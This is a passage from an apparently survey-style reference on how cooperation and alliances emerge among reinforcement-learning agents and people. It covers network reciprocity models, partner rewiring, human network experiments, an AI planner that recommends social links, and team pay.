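The agents formed alliances in the tests without sharing rewards, but they had learned their habits in training, where others might share with them. Baker later found that agents generally did better when told, falsely, that their information was unreliable. Their cooperation may therefore depend partly on treating strangers as possible partners. To find out whether it would last among selfish agents, researchers would have to let these agents keep learning from their own rewards alone.

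### Who pays for an alliance

An alliance can create reward for its members or take reward from others:

| Game | Help from the designer | What the agent left out gets | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifting | Enforced contracts | 0 instead of 1/3 | Unchanged |
| Propose-Accept | Bargaining rules and binding agreements | 0 | Fixed once a coalition forms |
| Public goods with commitments | Proposals that bind only if all agree | Nobody is left out | Rises |
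| Prisoner's Buddy | Random sharing during training | 0, the same as without any pairs | Rises |
| Oasis | Random sharing during training | Most of the deaths | Rises |

In Prisoner's Buddy, the fifth agent is left out only because five is odd, and the two pairs take nothing from it. In Gifting, the pair's entire gain comes from the third player. Oasis combines both effects, because the agents spend less time dying, but one of them suffers most of the remaining deaths.

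The higher average reward in Oasis does not show that the excluded agent gained. If selfish agents each suffer a third of the deaths, and the excluded agent suffers 90% of them once an alliance has formed, that agent dies less often than before only if total deaths fall by more than 63% (a calculation not in the paper). There is too little food to keep all three agents alive for long. They could take turns going without, but they did not learn to do so.

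Averages over many games can also hide unequal rewards within each game. Gemp and colleagues describe the division in Bachrach and colleagues' experiments as fair because it resembles the Shapley value. But if three equally powerful agents play repeatedly and a random pair forms each time, each agent averages a third of the reward even though one agent gets nothing in each game. This may be acceptable if the same agents play many times and the excluded agent changes, though it is harder to defend if they play only once.

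In the StarCraft battles of Li and colleagues, by contrast, one unit drew enemy fire while two others attacked. It lost nothing by taking the damage because the units shared a team reward.

The possible alliances also depend on what the designer provides. Contracts let two strangers cooperate immediately, but someone has to enforce the agreement. Bachrach and colleagues' bargaining rules let agents negotiate unequal shares, and the game ends as soon as they agree, so no agent has a chance to betray an ally. Baker's agents need no enforcement during the test, but one designer must have trained them all. Separate owners probably wouldn't train their agents this way unless they expected others to do the same.

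### More players and changing coalitions

There is still fairly little research on learned alliances. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) notes that test environments with partly conflicting interests have received less systematic attention than purely cooperative or competitive ones. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) found in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that language-model agents can negotiate their own contracts. Such agents can also form temporary teams in the conquest game of *Cooperate to Compete* (2026).

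A game designed around betrayal may reveal little about alliances if agents learn from the wrong reward. So Long Sucker is a four-player game that Nash, Shapley and two colleagues invented so that players would need allies and eventually have to betray them. In *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, Sharan and Adak (2024) removed the negotiations and rewarded agents for making legal moves and finishing quickly. The agents reached about half the maximum reward, but that score mostly measures how well they knew the rules. Sharan and Adak acknowledge that the agents struggled with coalitions.

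Alliances may also be hard for an observer to recognise. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) tests a method for detecting them from the agents' internal activity. Twelve agents trained in three groups of four, and the experimenters made two agents swap groups after 10,000 of 25,000 episodes. The agents did not choose their groups, so the experiment does not test how coalitions form.

Larger populations make the choice of allies much harder. Five agents can divide into groups in 52 ways, and ten agents in about 116,000. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) simplifies the problem by limiting the number of coalitions and assuming that any two agents in a coalition benefit equally from each other and that each agent's reward is the sum of these benefits. If agents may belong to only one coalition, an agent that moves to increase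 its own reward raises the total benefit over all pairs of allies by the same amount. The moves must therefore end at a Nash-stable arrangement, whereas under equal sharing agents can keep switching coalitions forever. But these assumptions exclude games like Gifting, where a third ally adds nothing to what two can already win.

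## Models of cooperation on changing networks

Teams and contracts give a cooperator a share of the benefits it creates for others. Links between agents can bring those benefits back without any sharing. Suppose a cooperator's partners cooperate with probability p, and a defector's partners with a lower probability q. Cooperators then earn pb − c per meeting and defectors earn qb, so cooperators do better when

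p − q > c / b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the gap has to exceed 20 percentage points. This is the same threshold as for fully sharing teams, except that the gap replaces the chance of meeting a teammate. Cooperators therefore need a way to stay together. A network can provide one if agents deal only with their neighbours, the agents they are linked to.

In a team above the threshold, each member gains by cooperating, but on a network, cooperators may earn more than defectors on average even though each would earn still more by defecting. Whether cooperation spreads on a network then depends on how agents change their behaviour. Most network models assume agents copy successful neighbours, and only a few use agents that learn from their own rewards.

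### Fixed networks

The best-known result on fixed networks comes from *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006). In this model, a cooperator gives up c in payoff for each of its k neighbours, and each neighbour receives b. A defector gives up nothing. At each step a random agent dies and a copy of one of its neighbours takes its place. Neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. Biologists call this death–birth updating, but it can equally describe an agent that drops its old behaviour and copies a neighbour.

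Selection favours cooperation, in their sense, if a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors has a better than 1/N chance of eventually taking over the whole population. They found that this requires

b / c > k.

The reason is that copies settle next to the agents they came from, so cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It gains an extra b from that neighbour but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its advantage is b − kc. With b = 5 and c = 1, the advantage is +1 for four neighbours and −1 for six.

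Ohtsuki and colleagues compare the rule to Hamilton's rule, with 1/k in place of relatedness, where k is the number of neighbours. An agent with four neighbours is in much the same position as a team member that meets a teammate in a quarter of its encounters.

The result depends heavily on how agents change:

| Updating rule | Condition | k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 | k = 6, b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
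| Death–birth: neighbours compete for an empty place | b/c > k | Favours cooperation | Does not |
| Imitation: an agent keeps its own behaviour or copies a neighbour's, depending on payoffs | b/c > k + 2 | Does not | Does not |
| Birth–death: a successful agent's copy replaces a random neighbour | None | Does not | Does not |

Under birth–death updating, a cooperator competes directly with the defector next to it. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so both receive the same benefits. Helping lowers only the cooperator's payoff. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) extended this negative result to every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors on networks where all agents have the same number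 of neighbours.

The b/c > k rule also assumes that the game has only a small effect on an agent's success and that the population is much larger than k. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the condition was necessary but not quite sufficient. It fitted less well when agents had very unequal numbers of neighbours. For such networks, *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) replaces k with the average number of neighbours that an agent's neighbours have. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) uses an "effective degree" for networks whose links differ in strength, so a person with a hundred acquaintances and three close friends may count as having few neighbours.

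Even where the rule says selection favours cooperation, a lone cooperator in a population of 100 may take over only slightly more than 1% of the time.

### Agents that choose their links

Many real networks have far more links than the rule allows. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, studied 1,000 agents with an average of 30 links each. In the hardest case they examined, b was 2 and c was 1, whereas the rule for fixed networks would require b to exceed 30. Half the agents started as cooperators. Each event in the simulation changed either a behaviour or a link:

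1. With probability 1/(1 + W), a random agent compared its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and possibly copied the neighbour's behaviour.
2. Otherwise, the two agents at the ends of a link reconsidered it. An agent was satisfied with a link to a cooperator and dissatisfied with a link to a defector.
3. If both were satisfied, nothing changed. If only agent A was dissatisfied with B, A moved its end of the link from B to a random neighbour of B with probability p, and otherwise the link stayed.
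4. If both were dissatisfied, the link always moved. A kept it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p.

The probability p depended on the agents' total payoffs, Π:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Π(A) − Π(B)))), with β = 0.005.

A defector's neighbours are often good candidates for a new partner, because defectors look for cooperators too. The new partner could not refuse the link.

A cooperator may therefore fail to move its link away from a defector that earns more. At the start, an agent with 30 links has about 15 cooperating neighbours. A cooperator then earns about 0 and a defector about 30, so the cooperator succeeds in moving the link 46% of the time. If β were 0.1, it would succeed only 5% of the time. (These percentages are not in the paper.) This is consistent with the simulations, in which cooperators needed faster rewiring when payoffs had a stronger influence.

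W is the number of link updates per behaviour update. With 30 links per agent, cooperators died out when W was small and took over the population once W exceeded about 4. At W = 4, agents reconsider only about 4,000 of the population's 15,000 links in the time it takes each agent to reconsider its behaviour once. The threshold rose with the number of links because there were more bad links to replace.

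Near the threshold, the few surviving cooperators attracted many links and became hubs. When rewiring was faster, there were more cooperators competing for links, so the largest hubs were smaller.

Rewiring improves on fixed networks, but the improvement is hard to measure by comparing the two thresholds, because Ohtsuki and colleagues asked whether one cooperator could take over, while Santos and colleagues started with 500 cooperators. A better comparison is the baseline without rewiring that Santos and colleagues ran, in which cooperators lost.

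### Networks that change from outside

In the model of Santos and colleagues, agents choose to leave defectors, so it is not very surprising that cooperators benefit. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) removes this choice. Its networks change at random times, regardless of how anyone behaves, much as shift work or the seasons change whom people meet. Agents copy neighbours with high payoffs, and selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

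The main example alternates between two networks, each with two communities joined by a single link. One community is a star, in which every agent is linked only to a central hub, and in the other, all agents are linked to each other. When the network changes, the two communities swap structures.

With 17 or more agents, selection never favours cooperation on either network alone, however large the benefit. It can instead favour agents that reduce their own payoff to harm others. But if the networks alternate about as often as each agent updates its behaviour, selection favours cooperation once the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds about 7. In a larger example, with 1,200 agents in several stars and several dense communities, the threshold falls from 188.1 on a fixed network to 3.49 on alternating networks.

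Periodically swapping the structures of a star community and a dense community helps cooperators because they spread quickly in the star and decline more slowly in the dense community. On a fixed network, they take over the star but spread no further, because the link to the dense community exposes a cooperator to many defectors. After a swap, the remaining cooperators in the formerly dense community can spread there, while those in the former star decline only gradually. The advantage disappears if the network changes too rarely.

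In Su and colleagues' model, however, switching between random networks without communities made cooperation harder, because the changes broke up clusters of cooperators. Alternating between a sparse network and a dense one roughly doubled the required b/c compared with two networks of equal density. Alternating between periods of rapid and slow change lowered the requirement by about 20% compared with a steady rate, because clusters could form during the slow periods. *Bursty Switching Dynamics Promotes the Collapse of Network Topologies* (2025) found that switching individual links on and off also helps cooperators, especially where agents have many neighbours. One likely reason is that an agent then deals with only some of its neighbours at a time.

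### Copying others and learning from one's own rewards

An imitator compares its payoff with another agent's, while a learner compares the payoffs from its own actions. Take an agent whose four neighbours all cooperate, again with b = 5 and c = 1. It earns 16 by cooperating, while a defector surrounded by defectors earns 0. An imitator that sees both will copy the cooperator. But if the agent with four cooperating neighbours is a learner and tries defecting, it will earn 20 instead of 16.

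On a fixed network whose members do not react, defection is the dominant choice at every value of b/c. The b/c > k rule therefore describes what happens when successful behaviour spreads from agent to agent, and it gives a learner that maximizes its own reward no incentive to cooperate.

Neighbours can give a learning agent an incentive to cooperate by leaving when it defects. An agent that defects on a cooperating partner gains 1 once, but if the partner leaves, the agent loses 4 in each round without a cooperating replacement. Rewiring can therefore make defection unprofitable, as well as keep cooperators together, unless the defector can immediately find another cooperator to exploit.

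In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) found that fixed links can nevertheless help some learners. They used the Bush–Mosteller model, in which an agent looks for an action that meets a target payoff rather than for the best action. The agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action if the payoff was above the target, and less likely if it was below.

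In their main comparison, 100 agents sat on a ring with two neighbours each and played for 50 rounds. In one version they kept their places, and in the other the program shuffled them after every round. Agents started with an 80% intended probability of cooperating and a target of 1, and 5% of their actions were mistakes. The following values, calculated here from the model's formula, show what an agent intends after a single round:

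| Agent's action and its two neighbours' actions | b = 6, c = 1 | b = 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, both cooperate | 93% | 80% |
| Cooperates, both defect | 50% | 50% |
| Defects, both cooperate | 19% | 64% |
| Defects, both defect | 84% | 84% |

With b = 6, agents that cooperate with one another are satisfied and continue. Fixed places keep them together, whereas shuffling soon puts them next to defectors. With b = 2, mutual cooperation yields exactly the target, so it has no effect on what the agents do next. Accordingly, fixed places raised cooperation in the simulations at b/c = 6 but not at b/c = 2. At b/c = 2, the difference between fixed and shuffled places stayed small when Ezaki and Masuda varied the target and the error rate, so the result was not specific to one setting. At b/c = 6, the benefit of fixed places shrank as the number of neighbours grew.

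This pattern resembles the b/c > k rule, and experiments with people have found something similar. But the agents that produced the pattern here began mostly cooperative and settled for a good enough result. Ezaki and Masuda also cite an earlier simulation in which learners of this kind showed no benefit from networks.

Q-learning agents, which estimate the long-run reward of each action, depart more clearly from the b/c > k rule. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) varied the size of each agent's neighbourhood on square grids and on networks with hubs in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate size, whereas under the rule fewer neighbours are always better. They treat neighbourhood size as a measure of how much information an agent has, and conclude that too much information can reduce cooperation.

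### Learning whom to choose

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), learners choose their partners. At the start of each round, every agent sees the others' most recent actions and picks one agent to play with. The chosen agent cannot refuse, and it may have to play several games if several agents pick it. The two then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each knowing the other's last action. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. These are the payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each.

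Each agent has one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing, and both learn only from the agent's own payoffs. With random partners, agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With a choice of partners, they went through several stages, which appeared in the averages over 14 runs:

| Training episodes | Main development |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | Agents choose partners badly and learn to defect |
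| From about 2,500 | Agents learn to pick recent cooperators, and mostly exploit them |
| From about 5,000 | Exploitation falls as more agents retaliate against defectors |
| About 10,000 | Mutual cooperation becomes the most common result, and 90% of chosen partners cooperated last time |
| After about 15,000 | Most games end in mutual cooperation |

At first, choosing partners well helped defectors exploit others. Cooperation became worthwhile only once enough agents had learned tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last move. Defectors then found few agents to exploit, while cooperators attracted partners who cooperated with them.

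An agent that punished a defector by defecting in return became a less attractive partner in the next round, because the other agents could see that it had defected but not that its target was a defector. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most during the transition, partly because others punished defectors. Inequality between agents was also highest at that stage.

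A moderate amount of exploration worked best. When agents tried random actions more often, they passed through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end. When they explored too little, they failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

The extra 1 in every payoff may also have helped. It doesn't change the incentives within a single game, but it makes each game more valuable, and popular agents play more games here. An exploited cooperator gets 0 for each extra game, whereas under the payoffs used elsewhere in this reference it would lose 1, so being popular among exploiters would lower its total payoff. Anastassacos and colleagues did not report a version with those payoffs, or one that let agents decline to play. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), which combines partner choice with reputation and punishment, chosen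 agents also cannot decline, and they play ten rounds at a time.

### Learning when to leave

Partners in that simulation separate after each game. Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, gave agents lasting links and let the agents learn when to cut them. Agents had four links on average, and a few had many more. The main simulations used 50,000 agents and ran for 10 million rounds, with 30 runs per setting.

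Each agent learns separately about each neighbour. In every round, it decides whether to cooperate with that neighbour based on whether neither, one or both of them cooperated last time. At longer intervals, an agent that cooperated while its neighbour defected may cut the link. It learns whether to cut links from the total reward since its last opportunity to do so. After cutting a link, the agent looks for a partner similar to itself, so agents that mostly cooperate seek other cooperators and agents that mostly defect seek other defectors. Agents learn both decisions with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and 2% of decisions are random.

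Weng and Lee measure the difficulty of the dilemma by c/(b − c), which equals 0.25 for b = 5 and c = 1. Cooperation becomes easier as this ratio shrinks.

| Rounds between chances to rewire | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 90% in most settings up to a difficulty of about 0.18, then gradually lower |
| 100 | Falls sharply, especially above 0.15 |
| 10,000 | Partly recovers in easy dilemmas but stays low in hard ones |

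The value of 0.18 corresponds to b/c of about 6.6, so the familiar case of b/c = 5 is in the range where even learners that can rewire every round cooperate less reliably.

Rewiring at intermediate intervals gave worse results than rewiring very often or very rarely. Weng and Lee argue that this is because frequent rewiring lets agents escape exploitation, while long intervals let them build stable relationships. At an interval of 100 rounds, agents with few links suffered most, and even well-connected agents no longer became more cooperative over time.

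A further comparison, at a difficulty of 0.18, separated the decision to leave a partner from the choice of a new one. When agents cut links at random but looked for a cooperator to replace them, almost everyone cooperated if they could rewire every round, but this advantage disappeared at longer intervals between rewiring. When agents learned which links to cut but replaced them at random, cooperation was high except for a dip at an interval of 100 rounds. When they both learned which links to cut and looked for cooperators, cooperation stayed above 80% at every interval. This is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in cooperation in the main simulations, where agents also looked for similar partners.

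Part of the sorting is built into the model. Its rules let only exploited cooperators cut links and make defectors look for other defectors, although a defector would earn more from a cooperator. The agents learn how to use these rules but did not discover them. Weng and Lee mention phase transitions in their discussion, but their own map of the results shows no evidence of a sharp one.

### When rewiring fails

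A cooperator may gain too little from leaving a defector to justify the effort. With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator loses 1 per round on a link to a defector. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a random replacement brings it 5x − 1 per round on average. Switching therefore gains it 5x, which is 4 when 80% of the population cooperates but only 0.5 when 10% does. Random search helps cooperators least when they are rare, which is also when they most need to find one another.

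*Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (Khoo, Fu and Pauls, 2016) studies both the cost of searching and the quality of information. Its agents live on a grid and have permanent links to their closest neighbours and replaceable links to others. An agent that rewires drops the replaceable partner with the lowest reputation, which is the number of times that partner has cooperated. With probability p, it then links to the agent with the highest reputation within its search range, and otherwise to a random agent there. Some agents search only nearby, for free. Others search the whole grid but pay for each new link. Agents copy both the behaviour and the search range of successful neighbours.

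When all agents could search only nearby, cooperation rose at first but failed in the long run. No agent could have more than 24 partners, so cooperators could not become large hubs. When agents could search the whole grid, cooperation lasted. But if agents rewired slowly and cooperation was relatively costly, defectors that searched widely did best, because they could reach cooperators anywhere.

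Better information always reduced defection, but it did not always help the agents that gave up payoff to search widely. With the equivalent of b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators that searched the whole grid were most common when p was 0.15. At p = 0.5, they dominated early and drove out the defectors, but were then replaced by cooperators that searched nearby without losing payoff. Wide searching had become a public good, which reduced the wide searchers' payoffs and benefited everyone else. If defectors later returned, a population of local searchers might have trouble driving them out.

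Reputation in this model never falls, so an agent that starts defecting after cooperating a thousand times keeps its high score and continues to attract partners. In the simulations of Anastassacos and colleagues, by contrast, the record contains only an agent's last action, which makes a punisher look like an exploiter. Agents need to know what a possible partner is likely to do next, and neither record is always enough to predict this.

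Successful rewiring can leave some agents isolated. According to *Speaking of Opinions* (2026), changing networks tend to develop a core of cooperators with defectors at the edge. This protects the core but makes it hard for a defector to start cooperating, because its neighbours at the edge are mostly defectors. Weng and Lee's rule adds to the problem by matching an agent with others whose behaviour resembles its own past behaviour.

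The core is rarely closed, though, because agents in most of these models cannot refuse a new link. Khoo and colleagues tested a version in which the other agent had to accept the link and long links reduced both agents' payoffs. The right to refuse stopped agents that searched only nearby from free-riding on others' searches, but it also cut them off from the long links they had been receiving. Agents that searched widely took over in every setting.

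### Combining links with shared rewards

Models that combine rewiring with reward sharing are hard to find, even among recent work. The review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) describes a similar model. Agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma on two connected networks, and an agent that often wins may form a link to the other network, which adds to its earnings. The link is a reward for success, so it differs from reward sharing, in which agents agree to give up some of their rewards.

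The formula that Willis and colleagues derived for equal contracts suggests how the two would interact. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and shares the rest equally among its k neighbours, the neighbours take the place of the other n − 1 players, and cooperation pays when

b / c ≥ k × s / (1 − s).

For agents that keep half their rewards, the condition for cooperation becomes b/c ≥ k, almost exactly the rule for imitators on fixed networks. Sharing rewards with neighbours could therefore give learners an incentive to cooperate that fixed links alone do not. With b = 5 and c = 1, agents with four neighbours could keep up to 5/9 of their rewards and still have this incentive, while agents with thirty neighbours could keep only up to 1/7.

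Sharing also makes leaving a weaker threat against defectors. Suppose each agent has four neighbours and all agents cooperate except one. Without sharing, a cooperator that replaces its link to the defector with a link to another cooperator gains 5 per round. If agents keep half their rewards and share the rest, it gains only 2, because the defector was already passing on part of what it takes from everyone. Sharing also makes cooperating more rewarding than defecting for the defector, but only by 0.5 per round. Learners that could both share and rewire might therefore tolerate defectors for longer than learners that could only rewire.

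## Experiments with people in groups and networks

Simulated agents usually start by acting at random, but people bring habits to an experiment. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, report that in repeated games where players cannot punish others or change partners, cooperation usually starts at around 50–60% and falls to about 10% in the last few rounds. The common explanation is that up to half of all people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as enough others do, but stop when they meet too many free-riders.

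Placing people on a fixed network does little to stop this decline. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 play a public goods game on five kinds of network, from separate cliques to random links, and found no significant difference in average contributions. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) list many other experiments in which fixed networks did no better than random mixing. However, they found that cooperation held up when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, was larger than the number of neighbours, as the theory of fixed networks predicts.

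### Letting people change partners

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, compared four conditions, in which the network was shuffled every round, the network stayed fixed, players could change links rarely, or players could change links often. Cooperation stayed high when players could change links often and decayed in the other three conditions. Players who could change links often tended to cut links to defectors and form links to cooperators.

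Rand and colleagues recruited 785 people for 40 sessions, with about 20 people in each network. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), which reused the data, reports that a cooperator paid 50 units for each neighbour, who received 100, and that a fifth of all possible links existed at the start. So b/c was 2, and players began with about four neighbours. The rule for fixed networks would not have favoured cooperation under these conditions, so the experiment compared rewiring with fixed networks in a case where fixed networks were unlikely to support cooperation.

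The failure of slow rewiring suggested that cooperation benefits only when links change faster than some threshold. Wang and colleagues tested this with groups of 24 who played for 12 rounds. Players could change one, three or five links at a time, after every round, every third round or every sixth. They saw everyone's recent choices and decided whom to approach or drop. Anyone could cut a link alone, but both players had to agree to a new one.

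Even one link change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, raised cooperation significantly. There was no threshold rate of rewiring, and faster rewiring added progressively less. When players could change links at least every third round, cooperation mostly stayed between 80% and 100%, then collapsed near the end of the game.

Players rarely punished defectors by leaving them. Only 10% of link changes were deletions, and when players could change links every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals. The payoffs explain why. A new link to a cooperator was worth 4 points a round, while cutting a link to a defector saved only 1. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second set of games in which links to defectors cost more:

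| | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two linked cooperators | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator linked to a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector linked to a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Each of two linked defectors | 1 | −1 |
| Deletions as a share of link changes | 10% | 22% |

In seven of the nine games with rewiring, cooperation exceeded 90% in at least nine of the twelve rounds, even though the larger loss could have frightened people into defecting first. When players can choose their links, it matters whether a link is better than none, and a designer of artificial agents could adjust this directly.

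The 24 players in each of the 94 games came from a pool of only 108 people, so each person played about 21 games on average and the groups were not independent. Wang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but some of the behaviour may reflect experience that participants in other studies lacked.

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) placed 1,529 people in 90 networks and compared nine conditions that covered the whole range of rewiring rates. Cooperation was highest at intermediate rates. When links changed too slowly, people kept many links, even to defectors. When links changed too fast, defectors formed links with cooperators faster than cooperators could break them.

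The rules for making links probably explain much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. In the experiment by Shirado and colleagues, a program picked pairs at random and let one person in each pair decide, so a defector could impose a link on a cooperator. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, players could refuse a link. Most of the network simulations resemble the first arrangement, which suggests that the simulation results on rewiring speed may change if agents can decline a link.

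### Changing partners or treating them differently

In most of these experiments a player had to take the same action towards all neighbours, so punishing one defector by defecting meant defecting on every cooperator too. Cutting a link was the only way to single out one person. In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) studied 2,675 participants to test whether this restriction mattered. When people could choose a separate action for each neighbour, fixed networks produced as much cooperation as changing ones. Changing networks also produced high cooperation when players knew nothing about one another's reputation.

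A larger set of experiments in China supports the first result. Romić, Jia and Wang had more than 2,000 students play the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about trust and fairness, and varied the number of players who could treat each neighbour differently (Kobe University, 2025). This freedom raised cooperation, trust and fairness, made players richer and reduced inequality.

Rewiring may still increase cooperation. *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl and colleagues, 2011) had participants play a separate repeated game with each partner, and found that cooperation was higher when players could break links. *The strength of dynamic ties* (Harrell, Melamed and Simpson, 2018) found that the ability to change some links raised cooperation even in links that nobody could change.

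In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) found that letting people move around a grid did not noticeably change cooperation. Cooperators formed clusters, but these dissolved within a few rounds because those at the edge stopped tolerating defectors next to them.

In human experiments, earnings were usually more unequal in fixed networks than in networks where people chose their links. *The emergence of inequality in social groups* reanalysed several of these experiments and found this pattern in 14 of 20 comparisons. Adding the results of another study made it 22 of 28. Simulations raise the opposite concern, that rewiring enriches a core of cooperators and leaves everyone else behind.

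### A trained planner that recommends links

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), an artificial agent advised people on their links. Groups of 16 played for real money over 15 rounds, without knowing how many rounds to expect. Cooperating cost half of what it gave each neighbour. After each round, the agent saw the network and everyone's latest choice, and recommended links to make or break. Players could reject its advice.

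The planner was a neural network designed to process graphs. Training it on live groups would have taken too long, so McKee and colleagues built simulated players and fitted them to the behaviour of people in the comparison groups. A simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on its disposition, its number of neighbours and how many of them had cooperated. The planner learned by trial and error over up to 50 million simulated rounds, with a reward based on the players' earnings and the quality of its recommendations. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies, which learned similar policies, and tested one of the best on people.

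Across all conditions, groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. By the last round they had moved far apart:

| Planner | Participants | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 176 | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 208 | 13 | 57.0% |
| Rule that clusters cooperators | 176 | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 | 13 | 77.7% |

The second row is a partial replication of the 2011 experiment, since the planner followed the earlier design in proposing changes to a random 30% of possible links each round. Cooperation was again higher with changing links than in a fixed network, by 14 percentage points at the end. But it still declined over time, whereas Rand and colleagues reported that frequent rewiring kept it high.

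The clustering rule also did worse than its source would suggest. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), where the rule came from, studied 1,024 people in 64 networks. In that study, bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. The bots used only local knowledge, while the planner in the later study saw the whole network, so the two tests differ in more than their participants.

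The trained planner nearly always recommended links between cooperators and advised breaking every link between defectors. It recommended 58% of the possible new links between a cooperator and a defector, and advised breaking 50% of the existing ones. Early in the game it mostly brought such pairs together, and later it separated more of them. Defectors ended up with a few neighbours who were nearly all cooperators, while cooperators had many neighbours of both kinds.

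To test whether this pattern explained the planner's success, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule that imitated it, using only the players' last choices and the round number. The probability that the rule recommended breaking a mixed link rose from 4.8% in round 1 to 72.2% in the final round. In 14 further groups, the rule worked about as well as the neural network. The unusually high density of the planner's networks was not the cause of its success. Cooperation fell when a planner produced similar density without regard to who cooperated, and it fell steeply when one connected people as much as possible.

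Defectors under the trained planner earned at least as much as cooperators on average throughout the game. People's behaviour is therefore hard to explain by their earnings, and McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity played a part. The averages don't show what a particular cooperator would have earned by defecting, since the planner would then have advised others to drop that player. Still, agents that learn only from their own rewards could easily learn to defect under the same planner. This problem could not appear with the simulated players, because they followed a fixed formula and never learned how much they could earn by defecting.

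A planner that controls resources can learn a harsher policy. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained one to distribute a shared resource among people who could return some of it or keep it all. The planner was more generous when resources were plentiful and temporarily gave defectors less. This policy increased the group's total gains and left players with roughly equal shares.

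### Team pay

People in a team can share what they produce, but each person still bears the cost of their own effort. In the simulations, by contrast, the team reward averaged both the benefits and the costs of cooperating. Suppose one member of a team of six does work that costs that member 1 and produces 5 for the team. An artificial agent that learns from the team reward gains (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 by working, while a person paid an equal share of the output loses 1 − 5/6 = 0.17. Equal pay therefore leaves people with a reason to free-ride, which full reward sharing removes for agents.

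In 1997 the economists Nalbantian and Schotter compared several ways of paying groups in laboratory experiments. People shirked when they simply divided the group's revenue. Pay that depended on outperforming another team worked better than pay for reaching a fixed target. Monitoring individuals also produced high effort, but only with frequent inspections, which were expensive. A group's performance under one scheme also depended on which scheme had come before.

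Productivity can rise under team pay. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan studied a garment factory that moved from individual to team piece rates, and reported in 2003 that productivity rose by 14% on average. Workers chose when to join a team, so this was not a controlled experiment. The most productive workers tended to join first, although many of them lost earnings by doing so. Theory predicts that strong workers will keep weaker ones out when pay is shared equally. These workers apparently valued something about teams besides the pay, a motive that an artificial agent would lack unless its designer included it in the reward.

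### One's own group and everyone else

A nested public goods game lets people choose between helping their own group and helping a larger population that includes it. Buchan and colleagues ran a version in six countries, published in 2009, in which each person divided tokens among three accounts. A token in the personal account was worth 1 to its owner. A token in the local account was doubled and split among four people from the same area, so each got 0.5. A token in the world account was tripled and split among twelve people from several countries, so each got 0.25.

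Keeping the token is best for the individual, the local account is best for the group and the world account is best for everyone. The sharing weights from the simulations show how demanding the last choice is. If a person valued their own, their group's average and the population's average reward with weights ψ, φ and ω, the world account would beat the local one only when

0.25 > 0.5 × (ψ + φ) + ω/6, or ω > 3/4.

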